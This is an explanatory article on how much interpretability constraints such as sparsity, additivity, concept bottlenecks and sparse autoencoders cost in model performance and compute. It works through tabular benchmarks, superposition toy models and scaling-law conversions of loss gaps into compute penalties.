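# The performance cost of interpretability constraints in machine learning models

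## Interpretability constraints and the terms used to measure them

An interpretability constraint is a restriction that designers place on a machine learning model's weights, activations or architecture to make its workings easier for people to understand. Examples include limiting a decision tree to ten leaves and requiring 999 of every 1,000 weights in a language model to be zero. Such restrictions often make the model predict less well or need more computing to train or run. The performance cost is how much worse the constrained model does on these measures than a matched baseline, which is an unconstrained model trained with the same data, compute and tuning effort.

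Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimization problem. Training looks for the model f that minimizes

average loss of f on the data + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

The penalty is a soft constraint. A designer might add a small penalty for each leaf in a tree, with C setting how much a leaf must improve accuracy to be worth keeping. The hard constraint is a rule that no admissible model may break, such as the cap of ten. The appropriate penalties and rules depend on the domain. Rudin and colleagues observe that sparsity is usually part of what people mean by interpretability for tabular data, but hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels.

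*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume that every candidate model is already labeled as interpretable or not, and then ask what happens when training may choose only among the interpretable ones. This lets researchers measure how much a constraint reduces performance even while they disagree about how much it improves understanding.

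### Where a constraint acts

A small network might estimate how ripe a piece of fruit is from four sensor readings. Its input layer turns the four readings into three intermediate numbers, and its output layer turns those three into one score. A neuron produces each intermediate number. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the 12 weights in the input layer and the 3 in the output layer, which then stay the same for every fruit, while the activations change. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compare the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the variables in it.

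If a peach produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and the output weights are 1, −1 and 2, its score without the constants is 1×2 + (−1)×0 + 2×1 = 4.

A constraint on the weights might allow only five of the 15 to be nonzero. Each neuron would then depend on one or two sensors, and a person could trace the whole calculation by hand. Another constraint, nonnegativity, bans negative weights, so a higher reading on any sensor can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

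A constraint on the activations leaves all 15 weights free but limits how many neurons may be active for any one fruit. If the limit is one, the peach violates the constraint because two of its three activations are above zero. Different neurons may still be active for different fruits.

In a concept bottleneck, each neuron in the middle layer represents a named concept. The designer trains the three neurons to match people's scores for the redness, softness and smell of the training fruit, and the output layer receives only these three values. The values can still carry information that a person reading them would miss, which researchers call leakage. For example, a softness value of 0.7134 might encode the variety of the fruit in its last digits, while a person would read it only as "fairly soft".

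The remaining option acts on a reconstruction of the activations. The fruit network stays unchanged, and a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns to rebuild its three activations using only a few units at a time from a larger dictionary of, say, twelve. If the SAE returns (1.8, 0, 0.9) for the peach and the output layer uses those numbers, the score drops from 4 to 3.6.

Language models have the same parts in far greater numbers. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers, process one token at a time and are built much like the fruit network, with one set of weights leading into a wide row of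 neurons and another leading out. Researchers have put constraints on the weights, the neurons and the residual stream.

### Why ordinary neurons are hard to read

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, so anyone who tries to explain such a model neuron by neuron soon encounters them.

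Superposition is a hypothesis about why a single neuron can respond to several features. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share directions in the space of activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two neurons. Red is the pair (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Each neuron takes part in more than one colour, but some mixtures become indistinguishable. A dark red, made of one third red alone, has the same pair of numbers as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. The ambiguity disappears if no more than two of the three colours are ever present at once, but then salmon and white can never be represented. Superposition therefore works only when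 few features are active at a time.

If networks gain capacity through superposition, a constraint that removes it should reduce performance. But superposition and polysemanticity are less closely linked than they seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### Three ways to impose a constraint

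Developers can train a model under an interpretability constraint from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models. The network adapts to the constraint during training, but this method requires training a new model.

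Developers can also adapt an existing model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes B-cos language models, which developers build by replacing a pretrained model's ordinary linear steps with ones that push the weights to line up with the inputs that matter, then training the model a little further. Most of the original training carries over. The matched baseline is therefore the original model after the same amount of further training.

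The other route leaves the model unchanged and builds an interpretable approximation of part of it, as an SAE does. Reading the SAE's units doesn't affect the model's predictions, but feeding its reconstruction back into the model carries the reconstruction's errors into the output. Gao, Meng and colleagues use a similar test to distinguish intrinsic interpretability from after-the-fact explanation. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts are on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output, and they class SAEs as after-the-fact tools.

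In one intermediate method, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained a sparse model jointly with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They hoped the sparse model could stand in for the dense one.

### L0 and L1

Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of nonzero entries in a set of weights or activations, and L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The peach's activations (2, 0, 1) have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3. If they shrink to (0.2, 0, 0.1), the L0 is still 2, but the L1 falls to 0.3.

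People usually want a low L0, because each nonzero entry is one more thing to explain. Standard training cannot minimize a count directly, because it nudges each number in whichever direction reduces the loss, and nudging an activation from 2 to 1.9 does not change how many activations are nonzero. L1 does fall with every nudge towards zero, so many researchers penalize L1 instead. The usual SAE, for example, minimizes its squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 of its active units, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

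The trouble is that L1 keeps charging for size after a unit has rightly switched on. Take an SAE with a single unit that should have the value a, and call its actual value f. Training minimizes

(a − f)² + λf.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true value of 0.4 becomes 0, as intended, but a true value of 5 becomes 4.5 and a true value of 1 becomes 1/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this last case to illustrate the problem. An L0 penalty of the same strength would add 1 to the loss for any nonzero value. It would still remove the 0.4, since dropping it adds an error of only 0.16, and it would leave the 5 unchanged.

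This underestimation is called shrinkage. It worsens the reconstruction without necessarily reducing the number of active units, so part of the measured drop in performance of an L1-trained SAE comes from the training method rather than from sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the decision to switch a unit on from the estimate of its size and applied the penalty only to the decision. Their SAEs needed half as many active units for a comparable reconstruction. A hard limit on L0, like the one Gao, Rajaram and colleagues put on weights, also avoids shrinkage, because no penalty shrinks the entries that are kept.

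### Measuring loss and compute

For a classifier, performance is often accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Language models need a finer measure, usually cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Some sources instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

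Small differences in nats can matter a good deal. OpenAI has published the loss of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that. A constraint that raised the loss on that sample by 0.1 nats would cancel more than four years of progress at the older pace, or nearly eight months at the newer one. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because losses on different texts are not comparable. A base model's loss also does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It therefore does not measure how much a constraint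 would reduce the performance of a finished assistant.

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual measure is the splice cost, the rise in cross-entropy loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace a model's activations. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 nats, the splice cost is 0.1 nats. Many papers instead report loss recovered, which compares this rise with the rise from setting the same activations to zero. If zeroing them would raise the loss to 7.0 nats, an increase of 5.0, the splice cost is 2% of that increase and the loss recovered is 98%.

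Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Scoring one fruit takes 15 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly two FLOPs per weight. Training on that fruit also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about four more FLOPs per weight, for a total of about six. The same estimate applies to dense language models, counted per token instead of per fruit. Training is done once, while inference, which means running the model, requires computation on every use. Fixing a weight at zero does not automatically save computing time, because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

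### Four kinds of cost

When someone says that a constraint is expensive, they may mean any of four things.

A constrained model may perform worse than an ordinary model at equal compute. Elhage and colleagues tried an activation function called SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Before they added an extra normalization step, their SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller.

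A constrained model may also need more training compute to match the performance of an unconstrained one. This extra compute is often another measure of the same performance gap, so adding the two figures would count it twice. But a constraint can also make the search for a good model itself harder. Dziugaite and colleagues note that learning a short logical formula that fits the data can be computationally intractable even when learning a longer one is feasible.

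Inference compute and memory are counted separately. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparably capable dense models, for both training and inference. But training and inference compute don't always increase together. The modified SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues takes 50% more compute per training step than a standard SAE of the same width, and hardly any more to run. Memory can be the larger concern with SAEs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they can be orders of magnitude larger than the language model they are meant to explain.

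Finally, counts of a model's training or inference FLOPs leave out the work of labelling, whether people or machines do it. A standard concept bottleneck needs concept labels for its training data. Sparse models can be trained without them, but interpreting the trained model still takes labour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, all of them for simple tasks such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They expect that explaining complex behaviour in more capable models may require automated interpretability, which would replace some of the human labour with compute.

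## Why a constraint might cost nothing or a great deal

Theory based on work with tabular data, such as hospital records and loan applications, predicts that an interpretable model will often perform as well as the best unconstrained one, but theory based on research into the internal workings of neural networks predicts a large drop in performance.

### Rudin's case against assuming a trade-off

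Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that once such data is well prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

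Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Other comparisons on the COMPAS data give similar results. In *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), boosted trees and logistic regression both got 68% of test cases right, and a neural network got 67%.

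Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, correcting the data and training again. A benchmark on fixed datasets doesn't measure this gain. But a team could use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result, so the example doesn't show that the final model has to be interpretable.

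### Many good models, some of them simple

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason why an accurate simple model might exist before anyone has found it. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is close to the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ.

If the best model gets 20% of the training cases wrong and the tolerance θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most 21%. The set is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones.

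The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good enough. If 526 models chosen at random are the simple ones, the chance that at least one of them is good enough is above 99%. If only 0.1% of the class is good enough, there must be 5,156 simple models for the same chance.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. A large Rashomon set could consist of slight variations on one complicated model. To rule this out, they prove a second result under more natural conditions. The loss must change smoothly from one model to the next, and every complex model must have a simple one nearby. Whether short rule lists or small trees meet the second condition depends on the problem.

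The ratio that matters also depends on unseen data, so nobody can calculate it exactly. In practice, if several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends that practitioners working with noisy tabular data first train black boxes to see what accuracy is achievable, then look for an interpretable model that matches it.

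### The constraint as a smaller class of models

Dziugaite and colleagues show that a constraint can hurt, do nothing or help. They divide a trained model's expected error on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because training on a limited sample picks some other model.

Interpretable models are a subset of all the models considered, so restricting training to them can never lower the approximation error. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The standard bound on estimation error grows with the square root of d/m, where m is the number of training cases, so four times as much data halves the bound. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

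Suppose the best unconstrained model has an error of 10% and the best interpretable one 12%. Suppose also that, with 1,000 training cases, estimation error adds 6 percentage points for the unconstrained model and 2 for the interpretable one, and that both amounts vary inversely with the square root of the sample size.

| Training cases | Unconstrained error | Constrained error | Effect of the constraint |
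|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 6 = 16% | 12 + 2 = 14% | 2 points better |
| 4,000 | 10 + 3 = 13% | 12 + 1 = 13% | none |
| 100,000 | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% | 1.6 points worse |

The same constraint on the same problem helps at first and hurts later. The first stage, where the constraint helps, also appears in real data. *Improving Decision Sparsity* reports that, on the Adult dataset, boosted trees were 90% accurate in training but only 83% accurate on test cases, while logistic regression was 84% accurate on both.

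This analysis assumes that training finds the best-fitting model in the class, which can be hard under a constraint. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a short formula that is harder to learn than a longer one. The short formula has three "and" clauses joined by "or", over n yes-or-no variables. An efficient algorithm can learn the longer version, built from triples of variables, but the number of examples it needs grows with n³ instead of n. Requiring the short form therefore reduces the data needed but increases the computation.

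Sparse decision trees present a similar difficulty. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimize for sparsity take significantly longer to train. Better algorithms can remove much of this extra time. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches carefully near the top of the tree and takes the best immediate split near the leaves. It is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for finding optimal trees, with a negligible loss in performance.

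### What tabular benchmarks find

The usual unconstrained baseline for tabular data is a set of boosted trees, often hundreds, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations. An interpretable alternative is an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and sums the results, so a person can see how a single feature, such as age, changes a prediction. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that can also include terms for selected pairs of features.

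*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. It measures AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094, and XGBoost and the additive EBM were both about 0.0014 lower. On the 16 synthetic datasets, the EBM came first with 0.9350, against about 0.930 for the boosted trees. The paper's own compact rule models trailed these three by 0.006 to 0.014 on average. In this comparison, tightly limiting a model's size lowered AUC by about 0.01, while requiring additivity had almost no effect.

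Short decision trees can also handle many cases without help. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) lets sparse trees decide some cases and defer the others to XGBoost. When the trees could defer half of the cases, accuracy was within 2% of XGBoost's on every dataset, with an average of at most 7.5 questions per case. The deferred cases still go to a black box, however.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. The larger benchmark *TabArena* (2025) is less favourable to additive models. It rates methods with Elo scores, and after tuning and ensembling, LightGBM scored 1532, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so with a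 240-point lead, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets.

Elo depends on how often a method wins and ignores the margin. *TabArena* also reports how far each method's error is above the best on each dataset. If the best error were 10, the average gaps would put LightGBM at about 10.9, the EBM at 11.7 and linear models at 14.4. Requiring additivity therefore raises error by a fairly small but consistent amount, and requiring a purely linear model raises it considerably more.

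The gap to the best available model has since grown. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables before being applied to a new one. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes one that ranks third on the 38 of TabArena's 51 datasets that test classification. On the same 38, *TabAbax* (2026) reports an average rank of 65 among 99 methods for the tuned and ensembled EBM. But the two aren't a matched comparison, because the EBM is trained on only one table and some of the network's lead comes from pretraining rather than from the EBM's additivity constraint.

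An additive model with one curve per feature cannot represent interactions between features. For example, if a fruit is ripe only when it is either red and soft or green and hard, no sum of a curve for colour and a curve for softness can classify all four combinations correctly. Adding a term for the pair fixes this example, but other problems depend on interactions among three or more features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that additive models will lose accuracy where these high-order interactions dominate.

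### Why removing superposition should be costly

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a case where the constraint excludes most of what the network could otherwise represent. They trained small networks to compress a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then to rebuild the original:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's vector in the m-dimensional space. To rebuild a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's vector, adds a bias from b and applies ReLU.

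The network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, and it stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, using two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

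A simplified version shows why. Each of the five features is on (1) or off (0) independently of the others, and all five matter equally. If two features have a dimension each, the network rebuilds them perfectly but has no information about the other three, so its best output for each of those is the feature's average. For a feature that is on 10% of the time, that average is 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total error for three such features is 0.27.

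The five arrows can be arranged in a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and every bias set to −0.447. If only one feature is on, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each neighbouring feature receives 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, which the bias cancels. The other two features receive negative values, which ReLU turns into zeros, so the network recovers all five feature values exactly from two numbers.

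Errors appear only when several features are on together. If two neighbours are on, both of their outputs are too high, at 1.447. If two features that are not neighbours are on, both of their outputs fall to zero and the feature between them has an output of 0.447. The table gives the total squared error for the three arrangements, averaged over all combinations. In the middle arrangement, opposite arrows cancel if both features in a pair are on.

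| How often each feature is on | Two stored separately, three dropped | Four in opposite pairs, one dropped | Five in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0013 |

A rule of one feature per neuron allows only the first arrangement. When features are on half the time, the rule does not increase the error, because that arrangement is already the best of the three. When they are on 1% of the time, the rule makes the error about 23 times as large.

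Many features of language are much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. They expect that developers could remove superposition from a real model, but that doing so would make it perform much worse if the number of neurons stayed fixed. The early shortfall of SoLU models is consistent with this.

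A model can have more neurons without using many more FLOPs, though. Mixture-of-experts models do this by dividing their neurons into blocks and running only a few blocks for each token. If a model used compute only for its active neurons, Elhage and colleagues think superposition would probably no longer be the best arrangement, because a polysemantic neuron could be split into several single-purpose ones without using more compute. Real hardware is far from this ideal, but the difference between neuron count and compute matters for any comparison with a matched baseline, because such comparisons hold compute equal, not the number of neurons.

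Some polysemanticity also seems to bring no benefit, so removing it does not reduce performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made toy networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, by steering training towards a different solution. They also found that networks with more neurons per layer became more monosemantic but required more computation.

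### Features, data and noise

The two theories are compatible because they describe different conditions. In the toy model, the constraint's effect depends largely on how many useful features there are compared with the available dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that a network can keep its features fully separate as long as it represents no more of them than it has dimensions. With two features instead of five in the example above, the one-per-neuron rule would not reduce performance. Similarly, if age and past crimes carry nearly all the usable information in the COMPAS case, a limit of three rules excludes little of value. Predicting text draws on a great many rare facts, so a comparable limit excludes much more.

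The amount of data matters because a constraint can only reduce estimation error if there is some to reduce. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that the original toy-model experiments covered only the case of unlimited data. Those networks could not overfit, so the experiments measured how much a constraint hurts performance but not how much it might help by reducing overfitting. A hospital with only 500 patient records could see that benefit, because a model trained on so little data can overfit. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* likewise finds additive models most competitive with neural networks on small datasets.

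Label noise, meaning randomness in the outcome or mistakes in recording it, also favours simple models. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 15%. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the error rates become 26% and 29%, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. The remaining gap is also harder to detect, because whether a model gets a given case right now depends more on chance.

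*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes results on the training data a worse guide to results on new data. Analysts see this when they validate their models, and respond by choosing a simpler class, in which a larger share of models perform almost as well as the best one. When the researchers added label noise to four real datasets, validation selected shallower decision trees. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are noisy, and expect particularly noisy outcomes in medicine and criminal justice, where outcomes depend heavily on unrecorded events.

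At the other extreme, if the unconstrained class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Dziugaite and colleagues note that this can cancel the advantage of the smaller class.

A simple model can fall short even when the data are noisy. The next word in a text is often unpredictable, since many words could follow "I really like". But language models train on so much text that they can learn regularities that each improve the prediction only slightly, and a constraint that discards many of them still raises the loss.

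## Expressing a performance gap as compute or model size

A constraint that lowers accuracy by two percentage points may be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on the baseline. If baseline accuracy is 60%, the drop raises the number of errors per hundred cases from 40 to 42. If baseline accuracy is 98%, the same drop doubles the errors from 2 to 4.

Gaps in cross-entropy loss have the same problem, because a low loss is harder to reduce than a high one. They also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a constraint adds 8 nats to a model's total loss on a passage. The gap is 0.08 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, and 0.10 if it splits it into 80. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes cross-entropy loss as a common measure for comparing AI developers' models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure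 of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports publishing the figures but points out that tokenizers, datasets and training methods all change the score.

Researchers can make performance gaps easier to compare by converting them into compute or model size. They estimate how much training compute an unconstrained model would need to reach the constrained model's loss (the equivalent compute), or how large it would need to be (the equivalent model size). OpenAI researchers reported, for example, that GPT-4 running on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions performed like a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

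### From loss to compute

The conversion needs a formula that links loss to compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Fitting the equation gives the values of E, A, B, a and b.

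At about six FLOPs per parameter per token, the training compute is C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out how to find the best split. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives

L = E + A/N^a + B·(6N/C)^b.

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

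At the best split, then, the parameter term and the data term keep a fixed ratio to each other. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best number of tokens as C^(a/(a+b)). With these values, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so a single term can replace them:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−g), where g = ab/(a + b).

K is a constant that combines A, B, a, b and the factor of six. Solving for compute gives C = (K/(L − E))^(1/g). Dividing the compute that corresponds to the baseline's loss by the compute that corresponds to the constrained model's loss cancels K and leaves the compute penalty:

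compute penalty = ((L_constrained − E)/(L_baseline − E))^(1/g).

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values are often called the Chinchilla values, after the model they trained to test their results. Rounded, they are E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values come from ordinary transformers trained on one dataset and serve here only as an illustration.

The exponent is g = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154, so 1/g is about 6.51. If the baseline has a loss of 2.70 nats and the constrained model has a loss of 2.80, the penalty is

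((2.80 − 1.69)/(2.70 − 1.69))^6.51 = (1.11/1.01)^6.51 ≈ 1.85.

According to the fitted law, a compute-optimal baseline with a loss of 2.70 has about 470 million parameters and trains on 18 billion tokens, using 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. The constraint raises the loss to 2.80, which an unconstrained model could reach with about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 54% of the baseline's compute. The loss above the floor rises by about 10%, but because the curve is so flat, that corresponds to 1.85 times the compute.

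The constrained model would match the unconstrained model with 1.85 times the compute only if the constraint wastes the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the constraint instead adds 0.10 nats at every scale, the constrained model needs 1.97 times the compute to reach a loss of 2.70, and its loss cannot fall below 1.79 however much compute it uses. A single pair of losses is not enough to tell which case applies.

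### Equivalent model size

On the compute-optimal curve, the parameter term is a fixed share of the loss above the floor. The ratio of the two model sizes is therefore

((L_constrained − E)/(L_baseline − E))^(1/a).

In the example this is 1.099^(1/0.34), or about 1.32. The equivalent model is 24% smaller, with about 360 million parameters instead of 470 million. It also trains on fewer tokens, about 12.7 billion instead of 18 billion.

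If the smaller model trains on all 18 billion tokens, the data term stays the same, and the whole 0.10 nats must come from the parameter term, which is 0.456 for the baseline. The size ratio becomes (0.556/0.456)^(1/0.34), or about 1.79, so the equivalent model is 44% smaller. The same gap can therefore correspond to a model 24% or 44% smaller, depending on how many tokens the smaller model saw, and a figure for equivalent size is incomplete without that number.

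Ratios are also safer than absolute sizes. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares a best model size of 40 billion parameters, from a law fitted to one dataset, with an estimate of 73 billion for another dataset, C4. Using the paper's own fit to C4 changes the size ratio in the example only from 1.32 to 1.38.

### How errors in the fitted law change the answer

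Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it by extrapolating loss to unlimited parameters and data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor of loss among the problems with using it as a measure.

The original Chinchilla values fit the data poorly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the law, obtaining E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which makes g about 0.178. The original Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The table applies several versions of the law to the same pair of losses, 2.70 and 2.80.

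| Values used | E | g | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.85 |
| Only E from the refit | 1.82 | 0.154 | 2.02 |
| Only g from the refit | 1.69 | 0.178 | 1.70 |
| Both from the refit | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.83 |
| Fit to C4 | 1.87 | 0.176 | 1.91 |
| E left out | 0 | 0.154 | 1.27 |

The refit changes both numbers considerably but hardly changes the penalty. A higher floor raises the penalty because the same gap becomes a larger share of the remaining loss, while a steeper curve lowers it. These effects tend to offset each other because both versions of the law fit roughly the same measured losses. They may no longer do so if E is taken from one fit and g from another.

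Leaving out E while keeping g causes the largest error in the table, turning an 85% penalty into a 27% one. The calculation then assumes that more compute would reduce loss that no model could remove. Fitting a law without E from the start causes a smaller error. To match the slope of the Chinchilla curve at a loss of 2.70, such a law would need an exponent of about 0.057, and the penalty would be 88%. The law would become unreliable farther from that point because it predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero.

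Errors in the measured gap affect the compute penalty about as much as errors in the scaling law. In the example, each hundredth of a nat changes the penalty by 6% to 7%, so a gap of 0.09 nats gives a penalty of 1.74 and a gap of 0.11 nats gives 1.96.

All of these figures assume losses within the range of the fitted runs. Estimates outside that range can be very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative fits to four sets of training results, keeping those that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the fits to 300 times the largest training compute. Estimates of the compute required to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread arose because the standard fitting method failed to find the best fit. But in a synthetic example, estimates from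 two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts losses less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows.

A penalty calculated from small models has little support when applied to a model hundreds of times larger, even if the fitted curve passes through every measured point.

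### Measuring the penalty with an IsoFLOP comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training enough models to measure the penalty directly. An IsoFLOP comparison trains models of several sizes with the same number of FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget, the smaller models trained on more tokens. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest trained on too little text. For each budget, the researchers fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size.

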